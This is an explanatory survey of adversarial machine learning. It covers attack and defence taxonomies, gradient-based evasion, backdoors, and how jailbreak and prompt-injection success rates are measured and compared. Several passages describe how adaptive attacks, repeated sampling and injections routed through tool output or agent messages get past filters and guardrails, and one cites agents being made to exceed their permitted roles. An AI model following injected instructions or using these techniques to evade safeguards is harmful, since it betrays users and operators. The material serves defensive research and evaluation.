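# Classifying defences in adversarial machine learning, and what makes attacks succeed

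## Attacks, defences and how success is counted

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. A machine learning system gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, and this gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. They can tamper with the data, or they can look for inputs on which the learned behaviour goes wrong. In early work from 2004, two groups of researchers showed how to get messages past simple linear spam filters. In 2013 two other groups found an effective general method for fooling neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition and chatbots. The changes it made to an image could be too small for a person to notice. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification and glossary from the US National Institute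 of Standards and Technology, counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

### Kinds of attack

An evasion attack alters an input at the time of use so that the model gets it wrong. For instance, black and white stickers on a road sign can make a vision system misread the sign. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

A poisoning attack happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters data to change what the model learns. A spammer who adds mislabelled messages to a filter's training data may teach it to let later spam through. Poisoning is also the usual way to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A sign classifier with a backdoor might work normally but mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when someone has put a small yellow square on it. For this attack, the attacker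 has to alter both the training data and the sign.

Privacy attacks extract information about a model or its training data without changing the model's behaviour. For example, an attacker may query a model trained on hospital records to work out whether a particular patient's record was among them. Other privacy attacks reconstruct parts of the training data or copy the model itself.

Language models have introduced two more kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which people often confuse. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its developer forbids, such as giving dangerous instructions. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of an attacker who hides instructions in content that the model reads. For example, an assistant asked to summarise a web page might follow instructions hidden there and forward the user's private email to a stranger.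 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where a jailbreak goes against the intent of the model's designer and a prompt injection goes against the intent of its user.

### The threat model

Whether a defence works depends on the threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and the limits on the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists goals, knowledge and capabilities, and treats the limits as part of capability. It helps to list them separately as an attack budget, because two papers' threat models can differ only in these limits. The paper also notes that without a threat model, a claim of robustness tends to be either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

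One example is an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the model receives 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. A common threat model for this classifier is as follows.

- Goal: any wrong label will do. (A "targeted" attacker wants one particular wrong label, which is harder.)
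- Knowledge: the attacker has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's internals. With black-box access the attacker would see only its outputs.
- Capability: the attacker may alter the colour values of a photograph on its way into the finished model, but may not touch the training data or the model.
- Budget: each colour value may move by at most 8/255 of the scale, or about 3%. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values may move at once.

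The size of the change is limited so that the true answer stays the same. A slightly changed picture of a cat still shows a cat, so a classifier that now answers "truck" has made a mistake. This reasoning fails if the limit is too large. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 of the scale. An attacker who may move every value by more than half the scale can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, which no classifier could label, so the attack used to measure the 70% must have been weak.

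A per-pixel limit is also rather artificial. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels greatly and leaves the rest alone. Carlini and colleagues concede that the limit matches real threats poorly, but defend it because it is precise. They add that a model which fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. This is a judgement about models in practice, not a theorem, and a model that passes the per-pixel test can still be fooled by a sticker.

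An attacker's budget covers computation, queries and attempts as well as the size of the change. Many researchers give a defence little credit for making an attack take more computation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) counts two defences as equally robust if an attack takes one second on one and ten seconds on the other. Nasr and colleagues likewise assume an attacker with ample computing power. They accept that a defence may rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as much of cryptography does, but a few days on rented processors is far less than that kind of defence requires.

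### Evasion as a search

Training and evasion work on the same quantity from opposite ends. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that is large when the model gives little weight to the right answer. The evasion attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the attacker's problem is

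$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image, $L$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ is the budget, here 8/255. The condition under "max" means that no single colour value may move by more than $\epsilon$. Finding the exact maximum is usually out of reach for a network of useful size, so practical attacks are approximations, and some are much better than others.

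The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changes an image in one step. It uses the gradient of the loss to find the direction in which changing each colour value would increase the loss, then moves every value by the whole budget in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can do so much harm. If part of a model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs and a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average size of a weight, although each input moves by only about 3%. Random noise of the same size does little because its effects mostly cancel out.

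For a linear model, that one step is the best possible attack. A deep network is only roughly linear, so a direction that was right at the start may be wrong by the end of a long step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving any value outside the budget back to the limit. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels, taking seven during training and twenty in their hardest test. *CARD* (2026), a paper on passing robustness from large models to small ones, still tests with the same settings, twenty steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

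Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the training images using the current model, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to reduce the computation enough to make this practical. On handwritten digits, their model's error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained against FGSM with a large budget resisted only FGSM and had no resistance to PGD. Networks trained against PGD were far more robust.

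Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, give recent figures for the example above. They trained the same network, a ResNet-18, both ways and measured the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that it classified correctly:

| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (PGD, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.09 | 84.07 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 21.11 | 52.39 |
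| PGD, 8/255 | 0.00 | 43.10 |

None of the ordinary network's answers were safe, but testing it with FGSM alone would suggest that a fifth were. Adversarial training restores much of the accuracy lost under attack, but it lowers accuracy on clean images by eleven points and requires extra computation. The protection also depends on the perturbation budget. A network that Hou and Liu trained against changes of 1/255 kept 86.80% accuracy under PGD at that size, but only 20.50% at 8/255.

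### Counting successes

The table gives results under attack as robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Work on language models more often reports the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of attack goals, judged successful. These two ways of counting can give very different rates. If an attacker pursues a hundred forbidden requests, tries each ten times and succeeds exactly once on each, the ASR is 10% by attempts and 100% by goals.

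Even for images, accuracy under attack does not by itself determine the ASR. The adversarially trained network in the table classifies 43.10% of images correctly under PGD, so it gets 56.9% wrong, but it had already misclassified some of those before the attack. If only images it first classified correctly count as targets, and the attack never corrects a mistake, the ASR is 48.7%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on this convention. A program can check an image's label, but a person, a rule or another model has to judge whether an attack on a chatbot succeeded, which adds further difficulties.

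Success also depends on whether the attacker tailored the attack to the defence. A static attack is one the attacker fixed before seeing the defence, often by taking it from an existing dataset. Attackers design or tune an adaptive attack against the particular defence under test, and it can succeed far more often. Nasr and colleagues tested two prompt injection defences that reword the model's input. One sets trusted text apart with special markers, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's static attacks had an ASR as low as 1%, but an automated search against each defence raised it above 95% for both.

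An attacker who cannot see inside the target model may still succeed through transfer, where an attack built on one model also works on another. The usual method is to train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge and send the resulting inputs to the target. How well this works depends on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 50.0% under a seven-step PGD attack on the network itself. Its accuracy was 64.2% when they built the attack on a separately, also adversarially, trained copy, and 86.0%, close to the clean figure, when they built it on a copy with ordinary training. Someone who tried only this last attack might have thought the network nearly invulnerable.

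### What the attacker may know

Kerckhoffs' principle, from cryptography, is the usual answer to the objection that white-box tests exaggerate the danger because real attackers seldom have the model's parameters. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, held in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In machine learning, the principle means that a defence should hold when the attacker knows its design, because designs leak and attackers can often infer them. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but the reverse does not follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* states that a convincing threat model should at least grant the attacker the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries.

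The principle allows some secrets. Carlini and colleagues ask that a secret be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh randomness for every input meets both conditions, as long as the attacker is allowed to know its distribution. A fixed random vector added to all of a network's outputs does not qualify, because anyone who knows what an output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to recover the vector.

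### One success against every possible attack

One successful attack is enough to show that a defence can be broken, but showing that it holds means ruling out every attack the threat model allows, including those nobody has thought of yet. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes this as an asymmetry built into computer security, where observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. More ordinary testing helps little. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attacker may still find it, because attackers do not choose inputs at random.

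A better attack can only find more errors, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Its true robust accuracy on those images at that budget is therefore at most 45.8%, but the experiment gives no lower bound. Only a proof can provide one. A certified defence comes with such a proof, but the bound holds only for a stated budget and, in most cases, only for the particular inputs that someone has checked.

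The number of successful attacks needed to refute a defence depends on what its designers claim. One misclassified photograph refutes the claim that no attack within 8/255 ever works, but to refute the claim that 40% of test photographs survive every such attack, the attacker has to defeat more than 60% of them. The attack must also stay within the threat model. A successful change of 20/255 may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute a claim about changes of up to 8/255. A precise threat model therefore helps both attackers and defenders, because they can agree on what would refute the claim, even though testing can never confirm it.

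Researchers have gathered several kinds of evidence on such claims. Theorems can cover all attacks within a budget if their assumptions hold. New attacks on published defences test whether the reported result holds against a more determined attacker. Experiments that vary one factor, such as the number of poisoned samples, help show what makes attacks succeed. Benchmarks, leaderboards and public competitions test many models or attackers under common rules, and attacks on systems in use give some idea of what happens outside the laboratory. Reviews of published studies examine how researchers did their testing.

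## How attacks and defences have been classified

Comparing two results makes little sense unless they concern the same kind of attack, and researchers have long tried to sort attacks and give them standard names. Most schemes sort attacks by what the attacker wants and is able to do. Researchers agree less about how to classify defences. Some group them by the attack they are supposed to stop, others by when they act or how they work.

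### Three axes from 2006

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, presents one of the earliest schemes. Its main example is an intrusion detection system, a program that watches a computer network and labels each event as normal or as an intrusion. The paper classifies attacks on such a learner along three axes.

- Influence: a causative attack changes what the system learns, through its training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes or analyses the learner for weak points.
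- Specificity: a targeted attacker cares about one event or a few, such as one particular exploit. An indiscriminate attacker is content with any intrusion that gets through. There are many degrees in between.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets intrusions labelled as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors of both sorts that the system becomes useless.

In this scheme, poisoning is causative and evasion is exploratory. An attacker who feeds the detector misleading traffic so that it later ignores one known exploit is carrying out a causative, targeted integrity attack. If the attacker instead trains the detector to reject so many legitimate web connections that the administrator switches it off, that is a causative availability attack.

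Some attacks fit these axes badly. A backdoor attack requires tampering during both training and use, so it falls on both sides of the first axis. An attempt to find out whether a hospital's model was trained on a particular patient's record has no place on the third axis, because nothing is misclassified and the system keeps working.

Barreno and colleagues also matched defences to the kinds of attack:

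| Attack | Suggested defences |
|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Regularisation, randomisation |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Regularisation |
| Exploratory, targeted | Information hiding, plus randomisation for integrity attacks |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Information hiding |

Regularisation changes what the training program minimises. Besides the total loss $\ell$ on the training examples, it adds a penalty for complexity, and training looks for the model $f$ with the smallest value of

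$$\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the penalty, for instance the sum of the squares of the model's parameters, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. With a large $\lambda$ the model follows its data less closely, so planted examples have less influence, but so do legitimate ones.

With randomisation, the system sets the boundary between normal events and intrusions partly at random. This mainly hinders a targeted attacker, who has to push the boundary past one particular point and can no longer be sure where the boundary is. An attacker who can use any gap in detection is less affected. Randomisation also raises the error rate on ordinary traffic.

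Information hiding means keeping the attacker from learning the classifier's decision boundary. Barreno and colleagues themselves had doubts about this defence. They assumed that attackers know the learning algorithm, and thought it unclear how much a secret training set would help. If many organisations install the same public detector, an attacker can test intrusions on a private copy.

Barreno and colleagues also proposed ways of detecting an attack, which they left out of their table. After each round of training, the operator could test the detector on known intrusions and suspect tampering if it missed unusually many. A sudden cluster of events close to the detector's boundary between normal events and intrusions could mean that somebody was probing that boundary. They called all their defences speculative and left their effectiveness to future research, so the table records untested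 expectations about which defences help against which attacks.

### The system as a pipeline

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues gave a broader threat model in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), published in 2018 as *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* ("SoK" means "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey). They describe a deployed learning system as a pipeline in which a sensor or database supplies data, software converts it into a form the model can read, the model produces an output, and a person or another machine acts on that output. An attacker may interfere at any of these points.

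Evasion attacks can happen at different points in the pipeline. For example, if a car reads road signs, an attacker can put stickers on a sign but can't control the camera's angle or the light. An attacker who has broken into the car's computer can change individual pixels in the image file.

Papernot and colleagues combine this map of the system with the attacker's goals and capabilities, including how much the attacker knows about the model. They classify the goals using the traditional computer security triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. They treat privacy alongside confidentiality, so their classification covers the attack on the hospital's model.

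### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been trying to turn such schemes into a common standard since at least 2019, when it published a draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST replaced it with a new draft in 2023. The latest final edition, by Vassilev and colleagues (March 2025), classifies attacks along five dimensions.

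1. System type. Predictive AI assigns labels or numbers, as a spam filter does. Generative AI produces text, images or other content.
2. Stage of the life cycle. The attack takes place during training or after deployment.
3. Goal. The attacker wants to violate some property of the system, such as its integrity.
4. Capability. The attacker controls something, such as part of the training data.
5. Knowledge. The attacker may have white-box access, black-box access or something in between, which NIST calls grey-box. For example, a grey-box attacker may know a model's architecture but not its parameters.

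The split by system type is there partly because the two types develop differently. One company often trains a large generative model on text from the internet, and other companies then adapt it and connect it to documents, email or a web browser. Each step gives attackers another way in. Generative systems also have a fourth kind of violation, misuse:

| Violation | What the attacker achieves | Example |
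|---|---|---|
| Availability | Others can't get timely and reliable service | Poisoning a spam filter until it blocks ordinary mail |
| Integrity | The system does what the attacker wants | Stickers that make a classifier misread a road sign |
| Privacy | Restricted information leaks | Finding out whether a patient's record was in the training data |
| Misuse (generative AI only) | A user gets round the owner's restrictions | A jailbreak |

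In 2006, Barreno and colleagues used "availability" for attacks that cause too many errors. NIST also applies it to energy-latency attacks, which disrupt a service with queries that take excessive time or energy to process, even if every answer is correct.

For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use or the source code, or may only be able to send queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on the attacker, who can add training examples but can't choose their labels. This is realistic for malware detectors, because anyone can submit a file to the services that collect suspicious software, but antivirus programs decide how to label it. For generative AI, they list four capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, query access, and "resource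 control", meaning control of documents or web pages that the model will read.

A named attack is mostly a combination of a goal and some capabilities. An attacker who wants an integrity violation and controls both training data and later inputs can mount a backdoor attack. If the attacker can't choose the labels, it becomes a clean-label backdoor attack, which typically takes more poisoned examples. An attacker who controls a web page but has no access to the model can still attempt a prompt injection, which works because a language model receives its instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ends up running as a database command.

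The index by Vassilev and colleagues gives each attack class a code, but one technique can have several codes. Model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, has three, as an availability violation, an integrity violation and a supply chain attack. Prompt injection has a single code that appears under all four violations. The index also lists "supply chain" as a heading beside the violations, although it describes how an attacker gets in rather than what the attacker wants. In June 2025 NIST gave notice of an error on the page where the index begins, so anyone citing a code from that page should check it against the main text.

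### Defences filed under attacks

NIST has no separate classification of defences. It lists them as mitigations under the attacks they are for, usually with their weaknesses:

- Evasion: adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of the input) and formal verification (which uses mathematical methods to check a network's behaviour). Vassilev and colleagues consider these three the most resilient, but all of them cost accuracy or computation.
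- Availability poisoning: removing suspicious training examples, or training in a way that limits their effect. One early method leaves out any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added.
- Targeted poisoning, which aims to change the model's answers on a few chosen inputs: access controls on the training data, records of where it came from, and differential privacy. NIST describes these attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.
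- Model poisoning in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and send updates to a central server: rules by which the server discards odd-looking updates. A determined attacker can get round them by designing harmful updates that also satisfy the rules.
- Poisoned downloads: published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file. Training datasets are often lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address and replace its contents. The fingerprint will then no longer match.

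This arrangement is convenient for someone worried about a particular attack, but it scatters information about any defence that works against several attacks across the taxonomy. Differential privacy, the clearest case, is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record from a system's output. By definition, it therefore limits attempts to reconstruct records or to find out whether a given record was in the training data. It also gives some protection against targeted poisoning, since a single record can't change the result by much. But it doesn't stop people from copying the model, and several studies found that it failed to hide general facts about the training data, such as the proportion of records with some sensitive attribute.

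### The 2026 draft

On November 9, 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition of NIST's taxonomy, with comments due by December 18. The title is the same, and the summary describes the same hierarchy of methods, life-cycle stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge. In its announcement, NIST (2026) says that the draft focuses on agentic systems and has a separate index for attacks on them. An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The 2025 edition covered agents only briefly. NIST also now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

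The older schemes are difficult to apply to agents because one agent's output can be another's input. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) sorts prompt injection in multi-agent systems by the route the attacker's text takes. It lists fourteen routes: three through the user's input, four through the output of tools, four through messages between agents, and three through the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others.

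### Schemes made for defences

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort defences by the stage of a system's life at which they act: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment or inference. Removing suspicious examples before training starts is a pre-training defence, adversarial training is a training-stage defence, and checking a finished model for backdoors is a post-training defence. Deployment-stage defences address attacks on the stored model, such as changing its parameters in a device's memory. At inference, when the model is in use, a defence can examine each input as it arrives.

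The order makes it easy to see who can use a defence. A company that buys a finished model, for example, can't do much about the first two stages. The names can mislead, though, because Wu and colleagues use "pre-training" for what happens before training, while NIST and most researchers use it for the first and largest part of training a language model.

For backdoors, a single time axis is too coarse, because there are so many kinds of defence and several act at the same stage. It helps to add what the defence inspects, whether it runs offline or online (that is, while the system is answering queries), and what task it performs. Here are some methods that Vassilev and colleagues describe, sorted in this way:

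| Defence | Stage | Inspects | Use | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | Training | Training data, as the model represents it internally | Offline | Find poisoned examples |
| NeuralCleanse | After training | The model | Offline | Reconstruct the trigger |
| Meta Neural Trojan Detection | After training | The model | Offline | Decide whether there is a backdoor |
| Pruning or fine-tuning | After training | The model | Offline | Remove the backdoor |
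| Trigger detection | Inference | Each input | Online | Catch inputs with a trigger |
| Poison forensics | After an attack | Training data | Offline | Trace the poisoned examples |

The last column matters most in practice. Meta Neural Trojan Detection trains a second model to recognise models with backdoors, which requires thousands of example models. After a positive result, the owner knows not to trust the model, but the backdoor is still there. NeuralCleanse searches for a pattern that reliably makes the model misclassify images. If it finds the trigger, the owner can use it when repairing the model. Comparing the two by a single success rate would be a mistake, because the first detects models with backdoors and the second looks for the trigger itself.

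Language model defences have yet another set of labels. Nasr and colleagues group the ones they attacked by mechanism:

- Prompting defences reword the model's input, for example with special markers.
- Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them.
- Filtering defences use a separate model to look for attacks or harmful content.
- Secret checks rely on something the attacker doesn't know. For instance, the system may tell the model to repeat a secret code word while it reads a document. If the code word is missing from the answer, instructions in the document have probably taken over.

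*SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a finer scheme for guardrails, which are safety components that monitor or control what goes into and comes out of a language model. It describes them along six dimensions. The first three are when the guardrail acts (before, during or after the model produces its answer), what it uses to make decisions (fixed rules, a specially trained classifier or a general language model), and how much text it judges at once (individual words, whole messages or entire conversations). The other three are whether it is static or adjusts itself as it runs, whether it needs access to the model's internals, and whether people can understand its decisions.

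### Classifying one filter

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that can search the web, and puts a small trained classifier in front of the chatbot. The classifier scores every user message and blocks any message that scores too high. This defence is classified rather differently under the NIST taxonomy, the five life-cycle stages and the six guardrail dimensions.

Under the NIST taxonomy, the filter is a mitigation for attacks by users. These attackers have query access and usually aim for misuse. This classification shows a gap in the company's protection, because a prompt injection on a web page comes from an attacker with resource control and reaches the chatbot without passing through the filter. To cover that attack, the company would have to filter search results too. But the classification doesn't describe how the filter works, so a list of forbidden words would be classified the same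 way.

The company's filter leaves more routes open to attack when a team of agents replaces the chatbot. Only three of Nandy's fourteen routes go through user input, and a filter on that input doesn't check the messages agents send each other. Nandy tried all fourteen on a system of six agents whose written instructions included safety rules. About two thirds of the agents could still be made to exceed their permitted role in at least one way, and injections through tool output succeeded in 43% of attempts. Adding four defences inside the system lowered the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. One of these cleaned text much as the company's filter does, but at the boundary of every agent, and it reduced injection through tool output by 78%. Signing messages and tracking where they came from reduced injection between agents by 91%. These results are a reason to consider where a filter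 is placed before how good it is, though they come from one system and a fixed list of routes, and may not carry over to other designs or to attackers who find a new route.

In the life-cycle scheme, the filter is an inference-stage defence. That label is useful because it tells the company that it can add the filter to a chatbot it bought from someone else, without retraining anything. But the label leaves out the filter's own life cycle. Somebody trained the filter, so an attacker could have poisoned its training data, as spammers have tried to do with email filters. The filter is also a classifier that takes inputs from strangers, so attackers could try to evade it.

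The guardrail dimensions give the most detail. The filter acts before the chatbot answers, uses a trained classifier, judges whole messages, is static and needs no access to the chatbot's internals. How well people can understand its decisions depends on what it reports besides a score. Because it judges each message separately, it will probably miss a forbidden request spread over several messages that each look harmless. A filter that read entire conversations would be more likely to notice.

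Even so, two filters can share all of these labels while one stops half of the attacks and the other nearly all. The labels also leave out the threshold, which affects honest users as well as attackers. If the company receives 10,000 honest messages a day, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of them blocks 100. Raising the threshold would reduce that number but let more attacks through. Finding out how many attacks and honest messages a filter blocks requires testing it, preferably with attacks designed against it.

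### Names, gaps and strength

The most obvious benefit of classification is a shared vocabulary, which the field has only partly achieved. Nasr and colleagues use "prompt injection" for what Vassilev and colleagues, in their NIST report, call "indirect prompt injection". The NIST report also defines "direct prompt injection", in which the user is the attacker and tries to override the application designer's instructions. Two papers could therefore both report success rates for "prompt injection" but have tested different attackers, with different access and different victims.

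Classifying attacks makes it easier to see which ones lack a good defence, and NIST's list includes several. NIST describes protection against poisoned models from suppliers as a critical open problem, because the attacker may control the training code. It also calls for testing models that handle several kinds of data, such as images and text, against evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Some studies found that combining images and text made a model harder to fool, but in others, attacks on both at once succeeded.

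Classifying a defence does not establish how strong it is. Adversarial training with large FGSM changes and adversarial training with PGD have the same name, act at the same stage and address the same attack, but only training with PGD gave Mądry and colleagues' networks any resistance to PGD. Removing suspicious training examples has worked well against backdoors in some image classifiers, but Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which Activation Clustering and another method of this type were ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors. These methods also work less well against a stealthy attacker who has poisoned only a small share of the data.

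"Certified" is the only common label that implies a minimum strength, though that minimum may be low. Randomised smoothing, for instance, usually certifies its answers for only some of the test images, and how many depends partly on how large a change the attacker may make.

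## When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a higher attack success rate (ASR) often doesn't show that an attack is better, because the ASRs being compared may measure different things, or measure them badly. For example, if researchers test two jailbreaks on the same chatbot and report ASRs of 65% and 40%, the first isn't necessarily the better attack. Comparisons between two models or two defences have the same problem.

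### What an ASR estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use the analogy of a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one, doctors want to know what this means for future patients. Each percentage is an estimate of the survival rate among all patients of that kind, and the quantity being estimated is called the estimand. Comparing two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one would be invalid however many patients were in the trial, because the two estimands differ.

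The estimand behind an ASR is the probability that an attack succeeds, and it depends on three choices:

- The success criterion: which responses count as a success.
- The distribution of goals: what the attacker is asking for, and how common each kind of request is.
- The conditions: the attacker's access and budget, the model's settings, and so on. These include how many attempts the attacker gets at each goal.

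Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared if their estimands are comparable and each ASR validly measures its own estimand. Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee this. For example, if a developer trains a new version of a model on a benchmark's questions, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing in the new version as in the old one. Different procedures can also give comparable results. Testing a chatbot in English and in French requires different prompts, but the results can be compared if success means the same thing in both languages.

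### 392 attempts against one

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$, a single attempt works 1% of the time, but 392 attempts give $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. The attack is no better than before and has simply had more chances. (Real attackers learn from their failures and some requests are harder than others, so forecasting success over many attempts takes more than this formula.)

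In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that leaves the request alone and varies the settings the model uses to generate text. They compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported attack success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, both counted by goals. But for each request, Generation Exploitation produced eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one response per request, using the string it had reached after 500 steps of searching.

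The 89% therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, and the 31% estimates how often a single response does. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from these figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, using strings from different steps of its search. Even then, GCG would need extra computation for its search and access to the model's parameters.

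Huang and colleagues had concluded that the generation settings made models more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under every setting. On the 13B model, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all settings. As the settings made the output more random, the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose. This can happen because randomness spreads the successes over more requests. If 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the rest never do, the ASR is 20% with either one attempt or 49. If every request instead succeeds one time in five, the ASR rises from 20% with one attempt to nearly 100% with 49.

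Repeating a plain request can work about as well as a purpose-built jailbreak. A 2024 study by Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request, but tried the unmodified requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, which makes responses very random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak had scored 88% on this model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak that gets 50 attempts should at least have to beat 50 repetitions of the plain request.

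The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on Vicuna 7B, another open model. One wraps the request in a fictional scenario, and the other rewords it repeatedly. When the fictional scenario was allowed one response and rewording up to 25, their success rates were 32% and 64%. When each was allowed up to five, the rates were 66% and 16%. Rewording also had only one starting point in the second comparison, down from five, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

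Researchers also differ on whether the attacker may use a different attack for each goal. Suppose two jailbreak templates each work on 50 requests out of 100, with no overlap. Each has an ASR of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every request. Papers have used "Top-1" for both ways of counting. In tests of two attack families on three models, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found gaps of 18 to 33 percentage points between the ASR of the best single version of an attack and that of all the tested versions together.

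### When the judge makes mistakes

Let $a$ be the true probability of success. A judge recognises some share of the real successes, called its true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly counts some share of the failures as successes, called its false positive rate (FPR). A fraction $a$ of attempts succeed, and the judge counts TPR of those. The other $1-a$ fail, and the judge counts FPR of those. So

$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1-a)$$

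Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Its errors are of different kinds, though, perhaps because the systems write in different styles:

| | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| System B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

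System B looks 14 points more vulnerable, and readers of a paper that reported only the judge's accuracy would be unable to notice the mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case from practice, in which a jailbreak had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% when scored by a language model judge.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger disagreement when they tested eight attacks on three models, with 50 requests each. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu, for which models have seen little training text. Its ASR was 96.0%, the highest of the eight, under a judge that checked only for refusal phrases, and 2.7%, the lowest, under a language model judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were. In 31 of 50 responses that the researchers read, the model had translated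 the request back into English without answering it, which doesn't help an attacker but counts as a success under the first judge because it contains no refusal.

False positives inflate an attack's success rate more when the attack gets repeated attempts at each goal, because every attempt is another chance for the judge to err. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if errors are independent, a judge with a 1% false positive rate that scores 50 responses per goal would credit an attack that never succeeds with about 39.5% of goals.

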